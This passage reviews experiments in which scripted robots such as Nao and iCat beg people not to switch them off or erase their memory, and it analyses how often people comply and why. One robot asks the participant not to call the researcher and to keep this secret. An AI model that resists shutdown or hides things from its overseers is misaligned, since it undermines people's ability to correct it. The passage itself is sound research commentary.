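The children judged what an adult had done afterwards, when an interviewer asked them. While it was happening, more than half looked towards the first experimenter, but the researchers recorded a spoken response to the scene from at most 4% of the children, including exclamations such as "Woah!" Children can therefore disapprove of overruling a robot without doing anything about it. Their silence doesn't show that they were indifferent, because a child facing two unfamiliar adults has good reason to keep quiet.

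Robovie objected in front of every child, so the study cannot show how much its objections contributed to their disapproval. The comparisons with a broom and a person help show what kind of thing Robovie seemed to be, but not the effect of its words. After 15 minutes of games and a hug, some children might have disapproved just as much if it had gone into the closet without objecting.

### A robot afraid of forgetting

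In *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?*, Seo, Geiskkovitch and colleagues (2015) tested a situation closer to shutdown, in which a Nao robot expressed fear of a reset that would erase its memory. Participants in the 2007 study also expected iCat to lose its memory.

*A Simulated Robot versus a Real Robot* (Seo, 2015) describes an experiment at the University of Manitoba in Canada in which participants solved a Sudoku puzzle with Nao while it made small talk. After five minutes, Nao began to twitch, stutter and suggest impossible answers, and it grew steadily worse. It finally told the participant that it had a computer virus, that the only cure was to erase its memory and that it didn't want to forget anything. If the participant proposed fetching the researcher, Nao asked them not to.

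A few minutes later, the researcher came in looking bored and pressed a pretend button on the robot's head. About ten seconds afterwards, Nao introduced itself in a different voice and asked for the participant's name, as if they had never met.

Participants then rated how strongly they felt each of 24 emotions, such as "sympathetic", "upset" and "tender", on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings add up to a score between 24 and 120. Some participants had gone through the same events with a simulated Nao, which was either animated on a screen or shown in live video as if standing on the real table.

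| Robot | Participants | Mean empathy score |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, with fault, fear and reset | 12 | 66 |
| Physical, with none of these | 12 | 55 |
| Simulated in live video, with fault, fear and reset | 13 | 56 |
| Simulated on screen, with fault, fear and reset | 14 | 55 |

People felt statistically significantly more for the physical robot than for either simulation. They felt about as much for the simulated robots as for the physical robot to which nothing bad had happened. Shen (2015), in *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, similarly found that 120 children were more likely to judge it morally wrong to hit a humanoid robot with a book than to hit a virtual character. But Seo and colleagues point out that their simulated robots looked smaller and made no gear noise, so a physical body was not the only difference.

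The two main results also almost certainly depend on the same group of 12 people, because the physical robot's average and standard deviation are identical in both comparisons. If those 12 were unusually soft-hearted, they would have made the reset look more moving and the simulations less moving. The difference between 66 and 55 is less than half a point per emotion, and its p-value is about 0.05, the usual cutoff for statistical significance.

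The group with a score of 55 also doesn't show how much the robot's fear contributed, because the researchers removed the fault, the fear and the reset together. The list of emotions includes "alarmed", "bothered" and "uneasy", which people might well feel when a machine twitches and talks nonsense, even if they have no sympathy for it. A fairer comparison would have used a Nao that broke down and lost its memory without saying that it was afraid.

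Participants had no say in the reset, so the scores measure their feelings, not a decision. The researchers gave them one small choice by having the robot ask them to keep its secret, but don't report how many kept it.

### Cans and off switches

Only the first tower experiment compared an objecting robot with one that did not object, while keeping the events beforehand the same. In that experiment, four of ten people (40%) gave way, compared with 13 of 43 (30%) in the 2018 switch-off experiment. The margin of error on this 10-point difference is more than 30 points, and the tower robot had an advantage because it could refuse.

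These numbers are no evidence that people are more receptive to a robot's objection when it is objecting to being switched off. A robot can apparently sway some people by objecting to the destruction of a tower of cans, without mentioning darkness or death. To compare the two kinds of objection directly, researchers could have the same Nao object either to being switched off or to losing its tower, with a silent condition for each. Participants would need to knock the tower down by hand, so that the robot could object but not refuse.

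## How much an objection delays or prevents shutdown

In three experiments with published counts, people decided whether to switch off a robot that objected. Of the 187 people who heard an objection, 48, or about one in four, counted as leaving the robot on. Nobody left the robot on in the 2007 experiment, but about a third of those who heard an objection did in each of the two later ones.

The table sets the three beside the 2025 robot-arm study, in which the robot never objected.

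| | 2007 | 2018 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Bartneck and colleagues | Horstmann and colleagues | Őrsi and colleagues | Oberlender and Erel |
| Robot | iCat | Nao | Nao | Industrial arm |
| People analysed | 38 | 85 | 106 | 40 |
| Wording | Instruction beforehand, then an order | Option, with no notice | Instruction beforehand, no reminder | Request at the end |
| At stake for the robot | Its memory and personality, for ever | The dark | The dark | Nothing (switching off prevents overheating) |
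| Silent condition | No | Yes | No | No group heard an objection |
| Left it on | 0 of 38 (0%) | 13 of 43 (30%) after an objection, 1 of 42 (2%) in the silent condition | 35 of 106 (33%), including people who were unsure | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| Clock starts | At the order, before the begging | After the objection, or after the announcement if Nao stayed silent | After the objection | No timing |
| Clock stops | Dial fully at "off" | First push | Start of the press, or telling the experimenter | No timing |
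| Mean hesitation time | 19.0 seconds | 10.0 seconds after an objection, 4.7 in the silent condition | 19.6 seconds | No timing |

The 2019 experiment has no column here because Spatola did not report how many people left the robot on.

### One person in the silent condition

Only the 2018 experiment can show what an objection adds, because it alone compared a robot that objected with one that kept quiet. In that experiment, 30.2% of people left the robot on when it objected and 2.4% did when it kept quiet, a difference of 28 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 13 to 43 points. Across that range, an objection would stop between about one in eight and three in seven people from switching the robot off.

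Even at the upper end of the range, fewer than half of participants left the protesting robot on. Oberlender and Erel write that participants in the experiment kept it turned on, but 30 of the 43 tried to switch it off.

Researchers often express such a result as an odds ratio. Among those who heard the objection, 13 people left Nao on and 30 didn't, which gives odds of 13 to 30, or 0.43. In the silent condition the odds were 1 to 41, or 0.024. The odds ratio is therefore about 18, but people who heard the objection were about 13 times as likely to leave the robot on, not 18 times.

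The figure of 18 also depends heavily on the one person who left a silent Nao on. If that person had switched it off, the odds of leaving the silent robot on would have been zero and the ratio infinite. If one more person had left it on, the ratio would have fallen to about 9, and with two more, to about 6. The difference in percentage points would have been much steadier, at 30, 25 and 23 points in those three cases.

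Most of the uncertainty in the odds ratio comes from the count of one person in the silent condition. The variance of the ratio's logarithm is usually estimated by adding up one divided by each of the four counts: 1/13 + 1/30 + 1/1 + 1/41, or about 1.13. That one person accounts for 1 of the 1.13. The resulting 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 2 to about 143, so the experiment gives good evidence that the ratio is above 1 but almost none about how large it is.

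### Zero of 38 and 35 of 106

The 95% interval is 0% to about 9% for the 0 of 38 people in 2007, 19% to 45% for the 13 of 43 who heard an objection in 2018, and 25% to 42% for the 35 of 106 in 2024.

The 2007 interval doesn't overlap either of the others. None of the 38 people in 2007 left the robot on, compared with 13 of the 43 who heard Nao object in 2018. If both groups had been equally inclined to leave it on, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 repetitions.

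These intervals account only for chance in who took part, not for the choice of whom to count. That choice matters most in the 2024 study, where Őrsi and colleagues counted people who told the experimenter they didn't know what to do. These people all switched Nao off after the experimenter reassured them. Counting only people who never switched the robot off would make the 2024 result 0 of 106, with an interval from 0% to about 3%.

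### The robot with the most to lose

Participants in 2007 had read that switching iCat off would permanently erase its memory and personality, and all of them switched it off. In 2018, the Nao robot said only that it was scared it would not get bright again, and three in ten of those who heard this left it on. One might have expected more people to refuse when the robot would lose its memory and personality. Bartneck told Popular Science that people hesitate particularly in such cases, but people can hesitate longer and still switch the robot off. No switch-off experiment has varied what the robot would lose.

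The time limit in the 2018 study can't explain why some people left Nao on when all 38 participants in the 2007 study switched iCat off. Horstmann and colleagues counted anyone who had not tried to switch Nao off within a couple of minutes as leaving it on, but everyone in the 2007 study would have met that limit. The eight people in its slowest group averaged 34.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 23.1, so none of them can have taken longer than about 92 seconds. The longest possible times in the other groups are shorter.

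The wording of the instructions is the most plausible cause of the difference between the 2007 and 2018 results. In 2007 an experimenter ordered participants to switch the robot off, while in 2018 participants were told that they could. Three of the 14 people who left Nao on wrote that they did so because they were free to choose, a reason that participants in 2007 could not have given as easily.

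According to *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, 37 of the 65 people interviewed in the Glasgow experiment said that they had not wanted to hit the robot but had agreed because they thought it was an essential part of the experiment. Only three refused. That robot made no objection, and hitting a robot is different from switching it off. But if instructions had a similar effect on the people in the 2007 experiment, many of them could have wanted to spare iCat without any of them doing so.

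The 2024 experiment complicates this explanation, because its participants also had an instruction and a third of them still stopped to speak to the experimenter. Perhaps people still waver when they have an instruction, but the instruction then settles what they do. In 2007 nobody was in the room to ask, so an unsure person had to decide alone.

Advance warning may also have weakened the effect of iCat's begging. The 2007 participants had known for more than eight minutes what they would have to do and how it would affect the robot, so they could have made up their minds before iCat objected. In 2018, both the option to switch off the robot and its objection surprised participants. But the 2024 participants also had notice, so notice alone doesn't make people ignore an objection.

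Who describes the loss may also matter. In the 2007 experiment, the researchers' sheet telling participants to switch iCat off also said that its memory would be erased. A participant could reasonably infer that the researchers had considered the loss and accepted it. Őrsi and colleagues, retelling the experiment, write that the erasure made iCat ready for the next session. The 2007 paper doesn't give this reason, but participants may well have assumed it. In contrast, participants learned of Nao's fear of the dark from the robot, and nobody in charge had told them that it was all right.

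The experiments also differed in ways that nobody planned. One robot was a desktop cat and the other a small humanoid with arms and legs. The experiments took place in different countries, eleven years apart. Two-thirds of the participants in 2007 were men, while two-thirds in 2018 and nearly three-quarters in 2024 were women. Bartneck and colleagues found no effect of gender on any of their measurements, but all their participants switched the robot off, so they could not have found an effect on whether people left it on.

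No study separates these causes, because each used one wording and one description of the stakes for everybody. Comparing the 2007 and 2018 experiments therefore can't show which cause explains a difference between them. A single experiment could test the effect of the wording by using the same robot and the same objection throughout, but giving half the participants an order to switch the robot off and the other half the option. If an order cut the share leaving the robot on from 30% to 10%, about 62 people in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it cut the share only to 20%, each half would need nearly 300 people, more than the total who have heard an objection in the three experiments so far. Varying the stakes as well would require further groups.

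### Unlike clocks

The 2007 and 2024 experiments measured hesitation differently, so it is a coincidence that their averages are so close, at 19.0 seconds in 2007 (across all four groups) and 19.6 seconds in 2024.

In the 2007 experiment, timing continued while iCat begged, so anyone who politely heard the robot out added the length of the begging to their time, even if they had never doubted what to do. In the 2018 and 2024 experiments, timing started only after Nao had finished objecting.

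The studies also differ in when timing stopped, though this matters less. Turning iCat's dial took one to two seconds on average, so stopping the clock at the first movement instead of the last would have changed little. The Glasgow researchers stopped timing when a person began to stand up, because they could not let anyone hit the robot.

A larger difference is whose times each study averages. The 2007 average covers everyone, since everyone switched the robot off. The 2018 average covers only people who tried to. The 2024 average again covers everyone, including the 35 people counted as leaving Nao on, who took about twice as long to decide as the rest. Without them, the approximate group averages for 2024 give about 14 seconds. The published 2024 average of 19.6 seconds is nearly double the 10.0 seconds of 2018, but those 35 people account for more than half of the gap.

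The 2018 experiment measured time the same way whether or not Nao objected. Among people who tried to switch Nao off, the objection added 5.3 seconds, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 10 seconds after allowing for the unequal spread of times. This is the only estimate of delay the experiments can provide.

The regression that Horstmann and colleagues published implies that the objection added about 9 seconds for people whose negative attitudes towards robots were one standard deviation below average, and about 1 second for people one standard deviation above it. The few very long times that also skew the other 2018 averages could have produced much of this difference.

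### Leaving people out of the average

Suppose ten people hear a robot object to being switched off. Eight press the button after 10 seconds and two after 100. If the experimenter comes back after two minutes, all ten have switched the robot off, and their average time is 28 seconds. If the experimenter comes back after one minute, the two slow people have not pressed the button yet. They count as leaving the robot on, and the average for the other eight is 10 seconds. All ten behaved the same way in the first minute of both cases, but the objection seems to cause much less delay in the second because the average leaves out the two people who took longest.

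The 2018 average has this fault. After an objection, it covers only the 70% of people whom the robot persuaded least, while in the silent condition it covers almost everybody. If each person who left Nao on is given a time of two minutes, roughly when the instructor returned, the average after an objection rises from 10 seconds to about 43, and the average in the silent condition rises from under 5 to about 8. The difference between the conditions grows from 5 seconds to about 36.

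These larger figures depend on when the instructor happened to walk in, so they are not better estimates of hesitation. If the wait had been ten minutes and the same 13 people had still done nothing, the average after an objection would have been more than three minutes. But the calculation does show that the 5.3-second figure covers only those who gave in to the instructor's suggestion, and greatly understates how long the robots stayed on.

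Medical researchers have the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They record that each of these patients lived at least that long, rather than discarding them or inventing a date of death, and draw a curve of the share still alive after each month. A switch-off experiment could likewise plot the share of robots still on after 5, 10, 30 and 120 seconds, with one curve for the objection and one for the silent condition. The plot would show both delay and refusal, and participants who left the robot on would not have to be excluded. Horstmann and colleagues published their complete data set with the paper, so anyone could draw these curves for their 2018 experiment. Őrsi and colleagues offer their data on request.

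### New experiments since 2024

Nobody appears to have replicated the 2018 experiment with its silent condition, so the 28-point difference still rests on 85 people at one German university.

*When a feature becomes a bug* (2026), a much larger study, measured willingness instead of behaviour. Its 519 participants, aged 16 to 75, rated how willing they were to deactivate a robot and how uncomfortable they expected to feel about it. The more discomfort people expected, the less willing they tended to be (correlation −0.455). The correlation is moderate, and expected discomfort leaves most of the variation in willingness unexplained.

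People's stated willingness can't replace a count of how many leave a robot on. More than half of the people interviewed in Glasgow had been unwilling to hit the robot but had agreed to do it anyway. Ratings of willingness could still help researchers choose which versions of a switch-off experiment are worth the expense of running in a laboratory, where each participant requires a robot and a hidden operator for a whole session.

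There also seems to be no published switch-off experiment in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, speaks for a robot that objects. In the 2007, 2018 and 2024 experiments, a hidden experimenter controlled the robot. The objections in 2018 and 2024 were a few fixed words that ended whether or not the participant replied. A robot with a language model could answer whatever the participant said, so the objection could become a conversation. Researchers could still count how many people left the robot on, but if they timed people from the end of the objection, they would no longer have an obvious moment to start timing.

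## Why an objection sways some people

Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 people who had left Nao on in 2018 why they had done so. Some gave more than one reason, making 22 in total.

| Reason for leaving Nao on | People |
|---|---|
| Felt sorry for the robot because it was afraid | 8 |
| Did not want to act against its will | 6 |
| Had a free choice | 3 |
| Wondered whether the robot would go on interacting | 2 |
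| Afraid of doing something wrong | 2 |
| Surprised by the objection | 1 |

One of the 14 people was in the silent condition and had not heard the robot express a fear or a wish. The first two reasons must therefore have come from the other 13, and since those reasons were given 14 times in total, at least one person gave both.

Respect for the robot's will and sympathy for it are also hard to tell apart. A 21-year-old man wrote that Nao had been fun to interact with and that he would have felt guilty about doing something against its will. The researchers took this as respect for the robot's will, but guilt towards someone whose company you enjoyed is close to sympathy. Two people independently sorted a quarter of the written answers, and their agreement was 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is acceptable, but a count of eight could have been seven or nine.

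People wrote down their reasons afterwards, so someone who had only hesitated until the instructor came back could have used Nao's objection as a more respectable explanation. The answers from the 30 people who heard the objection and still tried to switch Nao off are unpublished. If most of them also felt sorry for it, sympathy doesn't explain why the other 13 didn't try.

### Free choice and fear of mistakes

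A free choice isn't enough to make people leave a robot on. People in the silent condition were offered the same choice, and only one of 42 left Nao on. But having the choice may have allowed people to act on the objection.

It is also hard to attribute the objection's effect to a fear of doing something wrong. The paper's example is a 23-year-old woman who was not sure how to operate the robot. The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) describes such people as not wanting to mess up the experiment, but she was worried about the controls, which were the same when Nao was silent.

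When Nao said it was scared that it would not get bright again, a cautious participant might have heard a fault warning and left the robot on, as people do with a computer that warns against switching it off. Sympathy would then not be needed to explain the difference between the two conditions.

An objection also makes it easier to suspect a test. Of the 65 people interviewed for *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, four had wondered whether the order to hit Pepper was testing their morality, and three had thought of Milgram's experiments, even though Pepper did not object. Horstmann and colleagues concede that their participants probably knew they were being observed. None of the participants' published reasons mentions a test, but people who want to look kind have little incentive to admit that they suspected one.

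### Feeling sorry for the robot

Sympathy is the most common reason listed. If sympathy for robots works like sympathy between friends, people should be more reluctant to switch off a robot they like.

Horstmann and colleagues tested this with a mediation analysis, which checks whether one thing affects another by way of a third. They asked whether the social interaction made Nao more likeable, and whether people who found it more likeable hesitated longer or felt more stress. They measured stress with a questionnaire containing statements such as "I am tense".

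Likeability helped explain stress, though the effect was only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Its effect on hesitation time was about half a second, with a confidence interval that included zero. The researchers conclude that liking a robot affects how people feel about switching it off but not how they treat it.

That conclusion goes beyond what the analysis supports. The analysis of hesitation left out everyone who spared Nao, including all eight people who said they had felt sorry for it, so it can't show whether liking the robot led anyone to leave it on.

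Participants also rated the robot's likeability after deciding whether to switch it off. Someone upset at having switched off a robot that seemed frightened might rate it as more likeable for that reason, so the stress could have caused the higher rating rather than resulted from liking the robot.

Nearly everyone liked Nao, rating it 4.47 out of 5 on average. The functional groups must have averaged at least 3.9, even if everyone in the social groups gave it full marks. The researchers call the robot's likeability "rather low" after the functional interaction, but it can only have been low compared with the social groups' ratings. Because the ratings varied so little, an effect of liking on hesitation would have been difficult to detect.

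The number of people who left the robot on is a better test, and it doesn't support sympathy between friends as an explanation either. Five of 21 people left the social robot on, compared with eight of 22 for the functional one.

People can feel sorry for a robot without feeling connected to it. In Glasgow, about half of the 65 people interviewed saw Pepper as more than an object, but only 16 felt any connection to it. Twenty-four knew that Pepper was a machine but were still upset, stressed or anxious at the thought of hitting it. This kind of sympathy is a reaction to apparent distress and doesn't depend on ten minutes of jokes beforehand, so it fits the 2018 counts.

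If empathy explains why people spare the robot, those who are generally quick to feel for others should leave it on more often. The 2018 data can't test this because Horstmann and colleagues gave their participants many questionnaires, but none on empathy. The Glasgow paper cites an experiment in which people with high empathic concern took longer to hit a small robot bug.

### Respect for the robot's will

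Horstmann and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the objection made Nao seem to have a will of its own. People usually think only living beings have a will, so Nao seemed more alive, and switching it off felt like interfering with someone's freedom.

Six people gave reasons consistent with respecting the robot's wishes. A 20-year-old woman wrote that she had left Nao on because it had said it did not want to be switched off. If people act out of respect, a calm preference should work about as well as a frightened cry, because both express a wish. If they act out of sympathy, the fear should matter most. Nao's objection contained both a request and a fear, so the experiment can't separate the two motives.

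The researchers argue that people hesitated mainly because they perceived the robot as autonomous, partly on the grounds that likeability did not explain the hesitation. That reasoning works only if there are no other possible explanations, and surprise and curiosity have not been ruled out.

Participants rated Nao's animacy and human likeness, but the paper doesn't analyse these ratings. Comparing the ratings from people who heard the objection with those from people who didn't could test part of the explanation. Since the researchers assigned people to these groups at random, a clear difference would be good evidence that the objection made the robot seem more alive. Finding no difference would count against the explanation.

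Even a clear difference in how alive the robot seemed would not show that people thought it had a will, since something can seem alive, as an oak tree does, without seeming to have one. None of the questionnaires named in the paper covered whether participants thought Nao had wishes of its own or whether those wishes deserved respect. The decision could also have influenced the ratings, since someone who has just switched off a begging robot has a motive to call it a machine.

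Other evidence gives little support for reading hesitation as a sign that people take a robot for a living being. In Kyoto, hesitation time did not correlate significantly with animacy. According to *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, Bartneck's group later acknowledged that they had no empirical basis for this interpretation and had suggested it to stimulate discussion.

The autonomy explanation can also be made to fit opposite results. Before the experiment, the researchers expected the objection to work best after the social interaction, because a robot that had talked about its likes and dislikes would have a more convincing will. When the longest delays came after the functional interaction, they argued that the objection was more striking there because it was the robot's first sign of a will. Both arguments are reasonable, but since the explanation could account for either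 result, the observed one is only weak evidence for it.

### Puzzled or curious?

The functional group's long delay needs a separate explanation. People who switched off the objecting robot took an average of 14.4 seconds after the functional interaction, compared with 6.2 seconds after the social one.

Horstmann and colleagues attribute the longer hesitation after a functional interaction to a clash of impressions. For ten minutes Nao had confirmed answers and announced the next question, and then it cried out that it was scared. Participants needed time to explain this to themselves before they could decide what to do. Those in the social groups had already heard about Nao's birthday and its giant pizza, so they were used to personal remarks and didn't need a new explanation.

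The researchers describe this conflict as purely cognitive, meaning that people were puzzled but not distressed. They base this on the link between lower likeability and lower stress. But they report average stress only for all participants together, so readers can't tell how stressed this group was.

Levin et al. (2011), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, expected something similar from any first meeting with a robot. People come with broad, untested ideas, some perhaps from fiction, and a real robot is likely to contradict those ideas. In the 2018 account, the contradiction is narrower, between one sentence from the robot and the ten minutes before it.

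A clash of impressions can more easily explain why people were slow to switch the robot off than why they left it on. Someone puzzled by a sentence should work it out, or give up, well within two minutes. But eight of the 22 people who heard the functional robot object had not tried to switch it off when the instructor returned. Only one of the 14 people who left Nao on mentioned surprise.

The 2007 experiment offers rough evidence against the clash account. Begging must have been a greater change of tone for the unfriendly iCat than for the polite one. If such a change makes people hesitate, they should have taken longer to switch off the unfriendly robot, but they took about half as long. The comparison isn't exact, because being rude is not the same as being unemotional and the measured time included iCat's begging.

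*Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions* (Őrsi, 2024) studies how much unexpected behaviour from a humanoid robot can disturb people. The tension ratings from the 2024 switch-off experiment were taken after the decision, so they can't show that surprise came before it.

The rival explanation is that people waited to see what would happen next. Horstmann and colleagues themselves suggest this for participants who were enthusiastic about technology. A robot that suddenly pleads after ten minutes of reciting progress reports becomes interesting, and people who switch it off won't see what it does next. The social robot had been entertaining all along, so another personal remark gave people less reason to expect something new. Two of the 14 people who left Nao on gave this kind of reason. One, a 21-year-old woman, was curious whether the robot would keep interacting with her.

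Curiosity predicts the long delay after the functional interaction just as well as puzzlement does. It also explains why somebody might wait two minutes, though most people would presumably lose interest sooner in a robot that had stopped talking.

The video recordings might help to tell curiosity from puzzlement. A curious person would probably watch the robot and perhaps speak to it, while a puzzled one might look around the room or reach for the button and stop. The researchers recorded picture and sound with two cameras, but the paper reports only whether and when people tried to switch the robot off. A new experiment in which participants know the robot will say nothing more after its objection could be more decisive, because it would remove curious people's reason to wait but leave puzzled people with just as much to work out.

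### The people who waited

Participants' attitudes offer another clue. Horstmann and colleagues used regressions to estimate how hesitation time depended on negative attitudes towards robots and on technical affinity, which is enthusiasm for and trust in technology. Their published figures give these approximate differences for people one standard deviation below or above the average:

| Participants | Extra seconds after the functional interaction, compared with the social one | Extra seconds when Nao objected, compared with silence |
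|---|---|---|
| Few negative attitudes | 11 | 9 |
| Many negative attitudes | −2 | 1 |
| High technical affinity | 9 | 9 |
| Low technical affinity | −3 | 2 |

Only the differences in the first and third rows are statistically significant. The researchers conclude that people with strong prejudices against robots switch Nao off without much hesitation whatever it does, and that only the others respond to its behaviour.

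This pattern fits the curiosity explanation best, since people who enjoy technology would be the most eager to see what an unusual robot does next. It is also compatible with sympathy, because someone who dislikes robots is unlikely to pity one. It fits the clash account less well, because a sudden outburst from a businesslike machine should also puzzle people who dislike robots, unless they don't care enough to look for an explanation.

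The evidence for the pattern is weaker than the four significant results suggest. The objection's effect on people with high technical affinity did not differ significantly from its effect on everyone else. The two questionnaires may also overlap, because people who love gadgets probably have fewer negative feelings about robots. The paper doesn't report how strongly the two scores were correlated, so the table may be reporting the same finding twice.

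The few very long times in the functional group could also have produced much of the pattern in all four rows.

By chance, the functional groups started with more negative attitudes than the social groups (about 2.8 against 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5). This difference can't explain why the functional groups took longer to switch the robot off, because people with more negative attitudes tended to do so faster.

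These results concern only how long people took, so they say nothing about the 13 people whom the objection persuaded.

### If Nao had mentioned the weather

The objection and silent conditions differ in whether Nao spoke at all, as well as in what it said. People about to switch off a robot might stop if it suddenly said anything, even that it was raining.

No group in the 2018 experiment heard such a remark, and neither did any group in the 2007 or 2024 experiments. This makes it impossible to separate the content of the objection from the surprise of hearing one. With a few more conditions, researchers could separate sympathy and respect as well:

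| What Nao says when people may switch it off | Sympathy predicts that more people leave it on | Respect for its will predicts that more people leave it on | Surprise or curiosity predicts a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| "It is raining outside." | No | No | Yes |
| "I would prefer to stay on." | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| "I am scared of the dark." | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| The full objection of 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

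At least eight of the 13 people who left Nao on referred to its fear or its wishes, which suggests that the content of the objection did matter. A comment on the rain probably would not have persuaded three in ten people to leave Nao on, but it might well have persuaded one in ten, and it might have caused most of the delay.

The number of participants needed to compare an objection with a neutral remark depends on how many people leave the robot on after the neutral remark. If 5% did so, against 30% after an objection, about 35 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 15% did so after the neutral remark, each group would need about 120.

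Oberlender and Erel found that people spoke of death when a silent robot arm collapsed. Having a robot make a neutral remark instead of objecting would therefore remove its claim to be afraid, but not every thought of harm.

### Playing along with a character

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue that people respond to a character that the robot depicts, whereas the explanations so far assume that they respond to the robot itself. Theatre audiences know that the actor playing Polonius is unharmed when Hamlet stabs him, but they are still shocked. Similarly, people can know that Nao is plastic and motors while they talk to the little person it portrays.

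Clark and Fischer argue that people distinguish between a robot's machinery, the machinery seen as a depiction (like a puppet), and the character it depicts, and that they can switch between the three in seconds. They use this to explain why most of the children who met Robovie said it had feelings, while even more said a person could sell it. The two answers are consistent if "Robovie" means the character in the first question and the machine in the second.

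People differ in whether they treat a robot as a conversation partner. When the robot dog Aibo greeted people and asked how they were, some answered and asked it the same question. Another person paused for two seconds, then told it to go straight ahead. Fischer calls people who respond the first way players and those who respond the second way non-players. About half of the visitors to a university's robot receptionist opened with a greeting, and they were also more polite and made more small talk than the rest.

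On this view, someone who plays along with the robot would treat "Please do not switch me off" as a character's line and respond within the story, while someone who doesn't would hear a recording and press the button. People could therefore leave the robot on without believing that it felt anything, much like fictionalists about robot minds.

In a commentary published with the paper, Eng, Chi and Gray use a switch-off experiment as a counterexample. They argue that if people saw robots as mere depictions, they would have no trouble switching one off while it pleaded for its life. But people do have trouble, and in the experiment they apologised to iCat and told it that they really had to do it.

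This is less damaging than it looks. People talk back to ventriloquists' dummies too, so apologising to iCat could be part of playing along. All 38 participants then switched it off, as one would expect if they knew that the character's death was not a real one. (The commentary also attributes the iCat experiment to the paper on the robot version of Milgram's study.)

Blatter and Weber-Guskar raise a more difficult problem, which is that emotions about fiction usually don't make people act. Viewers of *The Shining* tense up in their seats, but they don't run out of the cinema. If people's feelings about robots were like this, they wouldn't affect what people do, yet people refrain from hitting robots or switching them off. Blatter and Weber-Guskar cite the 2007 experiment as evidence that people refrain from switching robots off, but everyone in that experiment switched the robot off. The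 2018 experiment supports their point better, since 13 people left the robot on, most of them out of pity or respect.

They suggest the theory could be rescued if people can separate the character from the machine in their thinking but not always in their feelings, especially when the robot is in the room with them. Clark and Fischer reply that emotions about fiction are real and sometimes lead people to act, as when Clark shouts "Watch out!" at characters in television crime films.

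A simpler explanation for the 2018 experiment is that even a faint motive could be enough to leave Nao on, since that meant sitting still for a couple of minutes, whereas running out of a cinema takes effort and wastes the price of the ticket. A faint motive would also explain why nobody left iCat on after a direct order to switch it off, but weak sympathy for a robot that people took to be real would explain this equally well.

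Bartneck complains that the theory is too complicated and too vague to test, and that no experiment has shown it to predict better than the media equation. Clark and Fischer answer that it fits the existing evidence and explains things that the media equation doesn't, such as why only some people respond socially. Bartneck has a point about the switch-off experiments, because the theory doesn't settle how people should react when the functional Nao objects. Clark and Fischer write that an inconsistency can make people notice the machine behind the character. An emotional outburst from the functional Nao was certainly inconsistent, so more people should have switched that robot off, but they didn't. One could also argue that the functional Nao had hardly been a character until it objected, and that people needed time to start playing along.

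If the depiction account is right, the people who leave the robot on should be those who played along with it long before it objected, by returning its greeting or chatting while they planned the week. Horstmann and colleagues recorded every conversation from beginning to end, so if they have kept the videos, they could check this without a new experiment.
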